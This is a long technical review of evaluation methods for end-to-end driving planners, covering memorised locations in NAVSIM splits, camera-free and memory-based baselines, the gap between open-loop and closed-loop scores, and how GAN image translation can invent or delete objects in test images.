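The planners with sensors lost 3.4 to 6.1 points, while Ego-MLP, which has no sensors, lost 1.5. If the change of training scenes affected all four planners equally, having seen the test places in training raised the sensor planners' scores by about 2 to 4.5 points. The 95% intervals, from a bootstrap over whole drives, are 4.7 to 7.6 points for DiffusionDrive's loss and 2.6 to 5.0 for LTF's. The researchers trained these two planners three times on each split, and every pairing of a run on one split with a run on the other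 showed a loss. They trained DrivoR only once on each split, so its 3.4-point loss is less certain.

The last two columns are the strongest evidence that the planners had memorised places. The advantage of the planners trained on the original split was largest within 2 m of a training drive and indistinguishable from zero beyond 5 m. If it came from better training data, they should have done better everywhere. DiffusionDrive gained about as much on new scenes from familiar streets (6.9 points) as on scenes it had trained on (about 7).

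LTF is an exception because the version trained on separate regions did better at unvisited places. Poh and colleagues traced this to about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore, and the difference nearly disappears without them. The comparison also provides little evidence about Las Vegas, where only 41 scenes were away from a training drive.

Much of the drop in score came from scenes that scored zero, whose share rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for DiffusionDrive and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. In the remaining scenes, the average fell by at most 1.4 points. Leaving the road sets PDMS to zero, so a small change in the plan can turn a high score into a zero. On one narrow street in Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive and LTF scored 98 when trained on the original split, but the versions trained on separate regions planned paths a few decimetres further left and scored 0.

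About half of DrivoR's loss came from small errors of this kind, in plans that left the road by less than 0.5 m. Nearly half of DiffusionDrive's loss came from plans that left the road by more than 0.5 m, which is harder to attribute to the scoring rule.

The four planners ranked in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between their scores changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 points to 4.2, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. A new planner that beats an older one by two points on the original split may therefore just be better at memorising streets.

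### Roads outside the camera view

DiffusionDrive and LTF also draw a map of their surroundings, a task their designers added to help training. About 65% of the area this map covers is hidden from the cameras, either outside every image or behind an obstacle. Both planners use only the current moment's sensor data, so they cannot fill in the hidden parts from what the sensors recorded a few seconds earlier.

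Poh and colleagues scored the maps by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true roads divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect map scores 1. DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 for visible road and 0.65 for hidden road when trained on the original split, but 0.54 and 0.48 when trained on separate regions. LTF scored 0.63 for visible road and 0.59 for hidden road on the original split, and 0.54 and 0.40 on separate regions.

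The planners can guess some of the hidden road, since a road usually continues past the edge of the picture. This probably explains why the planners trained on separate regions still got much of it right. But guessing doesn't explain why, on the original split, both planners drew lane centre lines slightly better where no camera could see them. In one scene the planners drew an entire hidden junction correctly, which they could only have done from memory.

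The map task did not cause the memorisation. When the researchers removed it and retrained the models once on each split, DiffusionDrive's drop stayed at about 5.5 points and LTF's grew from 3.5 to 5.8. DrivoR, which never had a map task, also did worse on separate regions.

Poh and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, a planner that detects objects and draws maps as intermediate steps, on a nuScenes split that separates training and validation locations. Its mapping score fell from 55.1 to 22.3, and its average collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Its detection score fell from 0.42 to 0.33, so overlap may inflate detection results too. But each version was tested on its own validation set, so harder scenes could explain part of any difference.

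### Two experiments without Pittsburgh

Three months earlier, a study from Bosch had reached a different conclusion. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) found that DrivoR could score well on NAVSIM when stored memories of earlier drives replaced its camera input. To test whether the ordinary, camera-based DrivoR also owed its score to places memorised in training, they removed every Pittsburgh scene from the training data and tested the planner on Pittsburgh scenes in NAVSIM's second version. Its score rose from 39.0 to 42.7.

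Löwens and colleagues repeated the test on Bench2Drive by removing two of the simulated towns from training. DrivoR's driving score in those towns was 61.0 with them in the training data and 61.2 without. They concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to be the main explanation for DrivoR's performance.

Poh and colleagues then removed Pittsburgh from the training data of three other planners and tested them on recorded scenes only. The table shows all the results for Pittsburgh. Scores on the two versions of NAVSIM are not directly comparable, because the second adds rules on traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping.

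| Planner | Test in Pittsburgh | Trained with Pittsburgh | Trained without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | Version 2, both stages | 39.0 | 42.7 | +3.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | Version 1 | 85.8 | 75.0 | −10.8 |
| LTF | Version 1 | 79.4 | 68.8 | −10.6 |
| Ego-MLP | Version 1 | 55.4 | 52.1 | −3.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | Version 2, recorded stage only | 68.3 | 48.9 | −19.4 |
| LTF | Version 2, recorded stage only | 62.3 | 46.4 | −15.9 |
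| Ego-MLP | Version 2, recorded stage only | 38.1 | 35.2 | −2.9 |

The planners tested on version 1 lost less than one point in the other three cities, so removing Pittsburgh had not made them worse in general.

The tests differ in what the planner sees and how the benchmark counts it. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the two stages of version 2. The first uses a recorded image, as in version 1. The synthetic images of the second show the same street from around the point that the human driver reached after four seconds, up to 2 m to either side. The software renders these images in advance from a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. Simulated cars react to the planner's car in both stages. The final score for a scene is

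score = s₁ × Σ wᵢ s₂ᵢ

where s₁ is the score on the recorded image, s₂ᵢ is the score on synthetic image i, and the distance-based weights wᵢ add up to 1. Poh and colleagues used only s₁, and the other cars in their test repeated their recorded movements.

Memorising a street could plausibly help a model less on the synthetic images, which show the street from positions off the recorded path and contain rendering errors. That alone does not easily explain the Bosch result, because the benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages. If DrivoR had lost a quarter of its first-stage score, as LTF did, its second-stage score would have had to rise by nearly half to bring the total to 42.7. This estimate is rough, because the benchmark multiplies scene by scene before averaging, but it suggests that DrivoR's first-stage score fell much less than LTF's, if it fell at all.

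In the comparison between splits, DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh and only 1.4 at unvisited ones, so its driving on recorded scenes in that city did depend on having been there. This is evidence against the explanation that DrivoR memorises less than the other planners. Chance might instead explain its 3.7-point rise. The Pittsburgh part of the version 2 test comes from only 19 drives, and the intervals that Poh and colleagues calculated from those drives are 13 to 17 points wide. Results also vary between training runs. On version 1, LTF's loss in Pittsburgh ranged from 5.4 to 14.8 points depending on which runs they compared. The rise comes from one score for each version of DrivoR, so it is weak evidence that removing Pittsburgh had no effect.

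The Bosch result is evidence against memorised places having a very large effect on DrivoR's two-stage score. It does not cover version 1 scores, which most published comparisons of planners use. For those, the later study provides direct evidence that three leading kinds of planner do worse on streets they have not seen. Poh and colleagues acknowledge that it remains open whether the same holds on synthetic images. Training DrivoR several times with and without Pittsburgh, and scoring each stage separately, would show whether the planner, the images or chance explains the disagreement.

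Leaving out a whole city also removes more than memorised places. The planner no longer learns how wide the lanes usually are in Pittsburgh or how its junctions look, and even Ego-MLP, which gets no visual input, lost 3.3 points. The loss of 11 points is therefore an upper estimate of how much memorising streets helped in Pittsburgh. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a more extreme case. SparseDrive was trained only on the Boston part of nuScenes, and the average distance between its plan and the human driver's path was 0.61 m in Boston but 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. Traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the traffic rules changed as well as the streets.

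### Choosing a split for the intended use

Overlap between training and test places is sometimes acceptable. A robotaxi company that operates in one city can train on every street it serves, and a test on those streets measures what its passengers will experience. The original NAVSIM split is closer to that situation than the split with separate regions. Memorised layouts still become a risk when a street changes. Poh and colleagues found places where the official map lacked a stretch of drivable road that was visible in the camera images. Planners trained on the original split also left it out, while those trained on separate regions drew it. A planner that relies on memorised layouts over camera images in this way could miss a new kerb or a closed lane.

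A split by district gives the relevant score for a car that will drive on new streets in a familiar city. A car that will drive in a new city should be tested on whole cities held out of training, which Lilja and colleagues consider the better long-term target for mapping research. They averaged over several choices of held-out cities because a single choice can be unusually easy or hard. With whole cities held out, MapTRv2 scored 21.4 mAP on nuScenes, compared with 26.2 on the split by district, and 45.5 on Argoverse 2, compared with 55.2.

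Some datasets do not allow this check. Waymo's dataset for end-to-end planners omits the vehicle's positions, as Löwens and colleagues note, so outside researchers cannot measure how far its test scenes are from its training scenes. Where positions are available, Poh and colleagues recommend reporting the score on separate regions beside the usual one. Without that separate score, a high NAVSIM score is evidence about familiar streets, and a camera-based planner will probably score several points lower on unfamiliar ones.

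## Checking whether the score depends on seeing the scene and driving well

A driving model can score well on streets that were not in its training data without using its cameras much, because in many recorded scenes continuing at the same speed is a good answer. A tester can check for this by removing some of the model's input and seeing whether the score drops. Even a model that does perceive the scene may drive badly once its own actions move the car. Checking for this requires comparing its open-loop scores with its closed-loop driving.

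### Scoring well on nuScenes without cameras

For several years, researchers compared planners on nuScenes mainly by L2 error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. They also counted how often the planned path hit another road user. In 2023, a small network called AD-MLP matched the leading planners on L2 error with no camera images, using only the car's own motion, known as ego status, and its past path.

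Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path came from a human driver and could reveal part of the answer. They built a version called Ego-MLP that received only the speed, acceleration, yaw angle (the car's heading) and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two planners, UniAD and VAD, and introduced a measure of the share of planned paths that hit a kerb or other road boundary.

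| Planner | Input | L2 error | Collisions | Kerb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP | Ego status | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| Straight on at the current speed | Ego status | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

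On the two usual measures, Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, did as well as planners that use them. Even always driving straight gave a lower L2 error than UniAD or VAD without ego status. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. But on the kerb measure, Ego-MLP's paths hit the road boundary almost twice as often as UniAD's, a problem the usual measures missed.

Li and colleagues also fed blank images to VAD without changing its ego status. Its detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but its L2 error rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m and its collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%. When they kept the real images and halved the speed input, the L2 error rose to 3.19 m.

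The same experiment shows how tests with altered weather can mislead. Artificial snow lowered VAD's detection score from 45.5 to 36.1, yet its collision rate stayed at about 0.3%. A tester who looked only at the collision rate would wrongly conclude that VAD copes well with snow, when its plans hardly depended on the images. Using a GAN that made perfect snow would not prevent this mistake.

Blanking the images is quick because it needs no retraining. If the score stays about the same, the test does not require the images. A large drop is harder to interpret, because it may have occurred only because training included no blank images. Retraining the model without cameras gives a fairer comparison.

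A planner can also get a worse score of this kind by learning more about the road. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to their own simple camera-based planner, its L2 error rose from 0.55 m to 0.96 m, but its kerb collision rate fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. On turns, its collision rate with other road users fell from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns make up only 13% of the test scenes and barely affect the average.

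NAVSIM was partly a response to these findings. It filters out easy scenes, replaces L2 error with PDMS, and changes the driving command. According to *NAVSIM*, planners on nuScenes usually received a command that depended on where the human driver ended up, which leaked part of the answer. NAVSIM derives the command from the lane layout instead. A network given only ego status scores 66.4 on NAVSIM's public leaderboard, far below the best camera-based planners. AD-MLP completes no Bench2Drive route without an infraction, which *Bench2Drive* attributes to the benchmark's smaller share of straight driving.

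### Replacing the cameras with memories of earlier drives

A low score for ego status alone shows that a planner needs more information, but not which kind. Cameras show both the fixed scene, such as lanes, kerbs and crossings, and the traffic at that moment. In August 2026, Löwens and colleagues separated the two by giving DrivoR memories of other drives through the same place instead of current images.

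DrivoR normally turns its camera images into 64 lists of numbers, called tokens, that summarise the scene. It then proposes several paths, scores each one and picks the best. The experiment changed where the tokens came from:

1. The researchers ran DrivoR's image network on every NAVSIM training scene and stored the tokens with the car's position and heading. This memory bank takes up 6.3 GB for all four cities.
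2. For each test scene, the software looked up the car's position and retrieved up to ten of the nearest memories within 20 m, with no more than one from any earlier drive.
3. A small network received each memory together with its position relative to the car and compressed the 64 tokens to eight.
4. The planner received these compressed memories in place of the camera tokens. The researchers trained the compressing network from scratch and trained the planner for five more rounds on memories.

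Most of the retrieved memories came from drives several weeks before or after the test scene. They could show where the lanes and crossings were, and perhaps how busy the street usually was, but not which cars were in the test scene. The planner still received the car's current speed, acceleration and driving command.

DrivoR scored 93.7 PDMS on the first version of NAVSIM with cameras, 91.1 with memories instead of cameras, and 72.9 with neither. The memories therefore recovered 18.2 of the 20.8 points that DrivoR lost without cameras. With memories, DrivoR outscored several planners that could see the traffic, including DiffusionDrive at 88.0. It scored 89.8 with a single memory per scene and 86.6 with a detailed map instead of memories.

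Löwens and colleagues attribute the result partly to the speed and acceleration readings. If the human driver had seen a red light, the car was often already braking when the test scene began. The planner could detect the braking, recall that there was a crossing ahead and continue to slow down, so its response could depend on what the human driver had seen.

The test also favors cautious driving because a slow car meets few other road users in four seconds. With memories, DrivoR tended to drive more slowly, especially where traffic was usually dense. Its progress score fell from 90.0 to 86.0, but its collision score fell only from 99.0 to 98.3. In the 5,409 scenes with a vehicle ahead, its PDMS was only 2.7 points lower than with cameras.

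The camera-based DrivoR may still respond well to other cars, but a PDMS of 91 is not evidence that it does, because a planner can reach that score without seeing them. The software supplied the memories of the street layout at test time, whereas in the previous section training had stored the layout in the planner's network.

### The same experiment in other tests

Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison on other benchmarks. RealEngine and HUGSIM are simulators that build realistic images from recorded scenes. The scales differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

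| Test | Cameras | Memories | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

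The two basic RealEngine tests make the clearest comparison because they use the same 14 scenes and short duration. Memories scored as well as cameras in the open-loop test but 16 points lower in the closed-loop test. The researchers point out that after the first step of a closed-loop test, the speed reading reflects the planner's own driving and no longer shows what the human driver was doing.

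When RealEngine inserted extra road users, the planner that relied on memories of the scene did worse than the one with no scene information. A planner that recalls an open road may drive into an obstacle that a more hesitant planner would never reach. But this test has only 21 scenarios, so the ranking of these two planners, neither of which used cameras, is uncertain.

Bench2Drive combines longer routes with situations that require a reaction, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Its driving score for a route is

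driving score = percentage of the route completed × product of the penalties

with a factor of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. Every route starts from a standstill, so the first speed reading contains no hint about what to do.

DrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes (9.5%) without an infraction with memories, compared with 30.5% with cameras. Five of the 21 involved a vehicle merging onto a motorway, which the planner could handle by always slowing down before the merge. Among the types of situation with at least 25 routes, its score fell most on those with pedestrians and cyclists, from 64.5 to 28.2.

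A closed loop does not ensure that a test depends on the cameras. HUGSIM's episodes last up to 56 seconds, yet memories lower the score there by only 4.2 points. Its 87 scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes, and Löwens and colleagues suggest that most of the scenarios are easy. They recommend long closed-loop tests with added road users that force the planner to react.

The experiment covers one planner design, and the researchers had to write their own version of DrivoR for Bench2Drive. With cameras, it scored 61.0, well below SimLingo, another camera-based planner, which scored 85.9. A stronger planner's score might fall by more or less without cameras. The NAVSIM result can be read with less caution, because one planner scoring 91.1 without seeing the traffic is enough to prove that such a score is possible.

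For other tests, the simplest safeguard is to check whether the results include a baseline that gets no camera input. If that baseline scores within a few points of the tested model, the model's score is weak evidence of perception. Similarly, a steering predictor tested on a straight road needs to be compared with a rule that always outputs "straight ahead".

### How small steering errors add up

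Perceiving the scene is still not the same as driving well, and simple geometry shows why a small error can matter. Suppose the front wheels of a car on a straight road point slightly too far to the right, and nothing corrects them. The car follows a wide arc, and after a distance s it is off its line by about

offset ≈ s² × tan(error) / (2 × wheelbase)

where the wheelbase is the distance between the front and rear axles. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and an error of 1°, the car is a metre off its line after 17.6 m, or about two seconds at 30 km/h. After twice that distance it is four metres off. In practice the predictor may steer back, if it can handle the off-centre views.

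The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. A model that alternates between errors of 1° to the right and 1° to the left will weave slightly but stay in its lane, while one that always errs by 1° to the right will leave it. The usual open-loop score, mean absolute error, is 1° for both.

### Similar errors, different driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well open-loop error predicts driving performance. They trained 45 steering models in the CARLA simulator, varying the network, the training method and the amount of training data, from 0.2 to 80 hours. At several points in training, they saved each model, measured its open-loop error and had it attempt 25 trips through a simulated town. The main results cover the half of the models with the lowest errors, tested in a town and weather that were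 not in the training data.

With images from a single forward camera, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of successful trips had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. The error therefore accounted for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in success.

For example, two of their models had similar average errors, and their steering over time looked much alike. But the first crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the second completed most of its trips. Averaging over thousands of frames had hidden a large, brief error that the first model made in a turn.

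The correlation rose to 0.54 when the researchers added test recordings in which something had pushed the car off course, and it reached 0.77 with two extra cameras facing 30° to the left and right. These images are closer to what a model sees after a mistake, so they test whether the model would steer back.

Changing the error measure also helped. Mean absolute error gave a correlation of 0.61 on the forward camera alone. Sorting the angles into left, straight and right and counting wrong answers gave 0.65. Adding up the errors over successive frames did not help, although it should have exposed a model that always errs to one side, so the build-up of errors is probably not the only reason open-loop scores mislead.

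Codevilla and colleagues also imitated a developer who changes one setting at a time and keeps the version with the lowest error. Choosing by mean squared error gave the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons. Choosing by a count of errors larger than a set fraction of the correct angle gave it in 10. With only 25 trips per model, some of the differences in driving could be chance. In one comparison, the model with an error of 0.0065 completed 9 trips and the model with an error of 0.0066 completed 14.

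### Passing one test and failing the other

A tester cannot tell from a correlation how often to expect a wrong verdict. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) measured how often open-loop and closed-loop verdicts disagreed for two open-source steering predictors, Autumn and Chauffeur, in 50 simulated scenarios. A predictor passed the open-loop test if its mean absolute error was below 2.5°, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The verdicts disagreed in 44% of scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, the predictor passed the open-loop test and failed the closed-loop one. In one scenario, the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 m from the lane centre.

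Ul Haq and colleagues' 2021 study added a third predictor, Komanda, and used 90 scenarios chosen to cover every pair of settings, such as each type of weather with each type of road. The verdicts differed in about 46% of scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda.

| Predictor | Passed open loop | Passed open loop, then failed closed loop | Failed open loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
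| Autumn | 53 | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 | 15 | 15 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 | 24 | 23 |

The three predictors failed 83% of all the closed-loop tests. The failure rate was 77% when they passed the open-loop test and 97% when they failed it. The two open-loop failures that passed in closed loop were borderline cases on short roads. An open-loop pass therefore lowered the chance of a closed-loop failure by only six percentage points. An open-loop failure was more informative, but a tester could mostly have guessed the closed-loop result from the overall rate.

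These percentages depend on the limits. The researchers chose 2.5° to correspond to a drift of one metre, assuming a speed of 30 km/h and a driver reaction time of 2.7 seconds. In that time the car covers 22.5 m, and a course 2.5° off takes it 22.5 × sin 2.5° = 0.98 m to the side. At 60 km/h the drift would be twice as large. If the front wheels were 2.5° off throughout, the car would follow an arc and end up about four metres away. The open-loop limit is therefore easy to pass, which makes disagreements more common. Ul Haq and colleagues say that halving the limit would change the counts but not their conclusion.

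The predictors were also trained on real images, while the comparison used simulated ones. The researchers matched simulated drives with similar stretches of the Udacity recording and found that the errors differed by less than 2.5° on average. But 2.5° is as large as the pass mark, and about a third of Chauffeur's matched pairs differed by more than that. Unfamiliar images may therefore partly explain the high rate of closed-loop failure.

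Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella later repeated the comparison and found better agreement, including on a small physical car. Open-loop failures matched closed-loop ones when the researchers looked at the place just before a failure, used similar-looking images and had accurate labels. This fits Codevilla and colleagues' example of the brief mistake in a turn, which an average over the whole drive conceals. The match is less helpful for predicting failures, because a tester usually needs a closed-loop run to find out where they occur.

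### What newer comparisons find

Most of this early work concerned steering predictors, but L2 error is still a poor guide for the larger planners of recent years. Wang and colleagues compared the L2 errors of seven planners with their driving scores on Bench2Drive. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, and the second-worst driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 m and the best driving score, 65.9. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the values in their table give −0.14. The correlation should be negative if lower errors go with better driving, but with seven planners neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

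PDMS does much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With eight planners, the 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.98, so the true correlation could be moderate or nearly perfect. It is hard to estimate partly because the closed-loop scores are noisy, varying by about five points when the same planner repeats the benchmark.

Some parts of PDMS predict the driving score better than others. Progress had a correlation of 0.83 with that score, and avoiding collisions only 0.45. The collision scores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so they do little to distinguish the planners. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying just three parts (collisions, staying on the road and progress) ranked the planners as well as the full formula did.

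Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving may not explain why the cautious planner dropped from third place to fifth. Wang and colleagues say the version of the scoring rules they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. The planner's caution may have hurt it in some other way, for example by leaving it stuck in traffic.

In Wang and colleagues' sample, planners with a PDMS between 88 and 92 had driving scores from 62 to 89. In the memory experiment, DrivoR with memories reached 91.1 on NAVSIM but only 34.7 on Bench2Drive. It was trained separately for each benchmark, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large. A correlation found among ordinary camera-based planners need not hold for one that gets its score in another way. It could also fail to hold if developers tune their planners to PDMS and find ways to raise it without improving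 the driving.

Comparisons within a single design give mixed results. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved copies from the training of each of two versions of one planner. The overall open-loop score and the progress score rose with closed-loop performance, but copies with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse. *iPad* suggests this happened because the other road users in the open-loop test did not react to the car. Copies with higher comfort scores also drove worse, probably because Bench2Drive often requires hard braking.

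Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Waymo report that found a more regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures. Within one family of models, failures fell predictably with error as Waymo increased data and computing power. The relation did not hold between different designs.

*DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark based on real traffic scenes, compared five planners. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop L2 error and drove worst, so the two rankings again agreed at the bottom. They differed at the top, where VAD had the lowest L2 error but UniAD drove best. The paper suggests that open-loop error is more informative on varied and difficult driving than on nuScenes.

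### When an open-loop score is still useful

An open-loop test works best for screening out bad models. In the 2021 study by Ul Haq and colleagues, running it first and stopping after a failure would have avoided 76 of the 270 closed-loop runs, and only two of those 76 would have passed. Each run took up to half an hour, so avoiding them is worthwhile. The other 194 passed the open-loop test and would still have needed a closed-loop one.

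Screening planners by L2 error is riskier than screening lane-keeping models by steering error. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop measures often penalise valid alternatives. For example, if the human driver waited behind a parked van and the planner safely goes round it, the planned path will be far from the recorded one. A high rate of planned collisions or road departures is a better reason to reject a planner than a large distance from the human path.

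Open-loop scores can also help a developer compare versions of the same design, as Waymo's result suggests. The developer should first check on a few versions that the chosen score improves when closed-loop driving does, since the collision scores in *iPad* moved in the opposite direction. Images from off-centre positions and separate results for turns make the comparison more informative. For an object detector, an open-loop test measures detection directly, but not how a missed object affects the driving.

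Guan and colleagues recommend checking claims about how well a planner drives with at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which other road users react. A planner that does well on only one of them may be benefiting from that test's flaws, such as a recording that doesn't respond to the planner's actions or a simulator's unrealistic images and traffic.

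## How a GAN makes test images and what it can change

A recording shows a street only in the weather and light of the day it was made. Image translation converts an image of one kind into another, which makes it a cheap way to test a driving model on the same drive in snow or at night. Such a test relies on semantic preservation, meaning that a generated image keeps the objects, road and lanes of its source in the same places. GAN training does not guarantee this. What a generator keeps depends on its training images and its losses, the numerical penalties that training is designed to reduce.

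### The generator and the discriminator

To train a translator from sunshine to snow, researchers need a collection of sunny street images (the source) and one of snowy street images (the target). The generator G takes a sunny image x and produces a new image G(x). The discriminator D takes an image and estimates the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is a real snowy photograph. Both networks train on the adversarial loss:

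L_adv = mean of log D(y) + mean of log(1 − D(G(x)))

The first mean is over the real snowy images y, and the second is over the sunny images x. Training adjusts the discriminator to make the sum larger and the generator to make it smaller. If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1, the sum is −0.21. If the discriminator cannot tell them apart and gives every image 0.5, the sum is −1.39, which is the result the generator is trained to produce.

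The adversarial loss rewards images that look like those in the snowy collection, but no term in it compares G(x) with x. A generator that ignored its input and returned some other convincing snowy street would score just as well. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) point out in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* that a large enough network could match source images to target images in any random order and still satisfy this loss. Designers therefore add other losses to tie the output to the input.

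### pix2pix and paired images

The most direct solution is to train on pairs that show the same scene in both forms. Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, did this with pix2pix. Its discriminator sees the source image next to the real or generated one, and a pixel loss compares the generated image with the real target:

L_cond = mean of log D(x, y) + mean of log(1 − D(x, G(x)))

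L_pixel = mean of |y − G(x)|

total = L_cond + 100 × L_pixel

L_cond rewards images that look real and fit their source. L_pixel rewards getting each pixel close to its true colour.

Isola and colleagues compared the losses by generating street photographs from maps of labelled areas such as road, car and building. A network trained on real photographs then labelled every pixel of the results. It labelled 80% of pixels correctly on real photographs, 66% on images generated with both losses, 57% with L_cond alone and 42% with L_pixel alone. The images generated with L_pixel alone were blurry. When the discriminator did not see the source, accuracy fell to 22% because the generator produced almost the same picture for every input.

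The pixel loss preserves large areas better than small objects. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high fills 0.08% of a 640 × 480 image, so losing that pedestrian hardly changes the mean loss. The discriminator does not make up for this, since it classifies small patches, usually 70 × 70 pixels, separately. Isola and colleagues describe this patch discriminator as a kind of texture or style loss.

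True pairs are also rare in driving, because nobody can record the same traffic in sunshine and in snow. Isola and colleagues trained a day-to-night version on pictures from 91 webcams. The buildings in such pairs match but the cars differ, so even paired training can teach a generator to replace vehicles. Rendered copies of recorded scenes, such as Virtual KITTI, give closer pairs.

### CycleGAN and the round trip

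Zhu and colleagues designed CycleGAN for unpaired collections, such as sunny and snowy images from different streets. It trains one generator, G, to turn sunny images into snowy ones and another, F, to do the reverse. Each has its own discriminator, and a cycle-consistency loss connects them:

L_cycle = mean of |F(G(x)) − x| + mean of |G(F(y)) − y|

total = L_adv(G) + L_adv(F) + 10 × L_cycle

The cycle loss measures how much the original sunny image differs from the one F rebuilds from G's snowy version. Minimizing this loss is meant to make G keep the cyclist in the snowy image so that F can reproduce the cyclist in the sunny one.

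But a round trip can also return the original image when the translation is wrong. Suppose the sunny and snowy collections each contain one street with a cyclist and one empty street. G turns the sunny street with the cyclist into the empty snowy street, and the empty sunny street into the snowy one with a cyclist. F reverses both changes. Every image looks real and every round trip returns the original, so the losses are as low as they can be, even though both translations are wrong. Zhu and colleagues saw a consistent swap of this kind when they used CycleGAN to turn photographs into label maps, where it sometimes switched the tree and building labels.

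Measurements in the CycleGAN paper suggest that the cycle loss gives only modest protection. On photographs generated from label maps, the labelling network was right on 52% of pixels for CycleGAN, 51% for the adversarial loss alone and 71% for pix2pix. Adding the cycle loss had a larger effect on accuracy averaged over classes, raising it from 11% to 17%.

CycleGAN still keeps most of a scene in many tasks, probably because its network learns to recolour an image more easily than to rearrange it. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the generator barely changed the picture. They suspected that the cause was its architecture, which they had chosen for changes of appearance. Keeping most of the scene is useful in a driving test, but the losses do not enforce it.

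### UNIT and the shared code

DeepRoad used a third design, UNIT, which Liu, Breuel and Kautz introduced in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks* (2017). UNIT assumes that a sunny and a snowy image of the same scene can share one latent code, a compact set of numbers that describes the scene. An encoder E₁ turns sunny images into codes, and a generator G₁ turns codes into sunny images. E₂ and G₂ do the same for snowy images. To add snow, DeepRoad encodes a sunny image with E₁ and decodes the resulting code with G₂.

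For sunny images, and leaving out constants, the losses are:

L_code = 0.1 × KL(codes, normal distribution) + 100 × mean of |x − G₁(E₁(x))|

L_cycle = 0.1 × KL terms for both encodings + 100 × mean of |x − G₁(E₂(G₂(E₁(x))))|

total = L_code + L_cycle + 10 × L_adv, plus the same terms for snowy images

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it penalizes codes that depart from a standard bell curve, so that sunny and snowy images use the same range of values. The second part of L_code penalizes codes that lack the detail needed to rebuild the image. L_cycle, as in CycleGAN, penalizes differences between an image and the version translated to the other weather condition and back. The two encoders also share their last layers, and the two generators share their first layers.

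Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing layers does not guarantee matching codes for matching scenes, and that even identical codes could produce two unrelated images. They rely on adversarial training to align the two image domains, but that training compares only collections of images, not matched pairs. When they turned satellite images into maps, the full system, which combines shared layers with cycle consistency, got 60.0% of pixels approximately right. This was only slightly better than cycle consistency alone (56.9%) or shared layers alone (56.8%).

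They also applied UNIT to street images but did not count the errors. When UNIT made computer-generated streets look like photographs, the buildings, roads and cars came out better than the people did, which is a concern for any test that involves pedestrians.

### Why a generator invents and deletes objects

Suppose 10% of the sunny source frames contain a truck, but 30% of the snowy target frames do. If the generator kept every scene as it was, only 10% of its images would contain a truck, and the discriminator could use the shortage to recognise them as a group. Inventing trucks removes this difference. Of 1,000 source frames, 100 contain a truck and 900 do not. To reach 300, the generator has to add a truck to 200 of the 900, or about 22%:

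share of truckless frames that gain a truck = (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.22

If only 5% of the target frames contained a truck, the generator could match them by deleting half of the trucks in the source.

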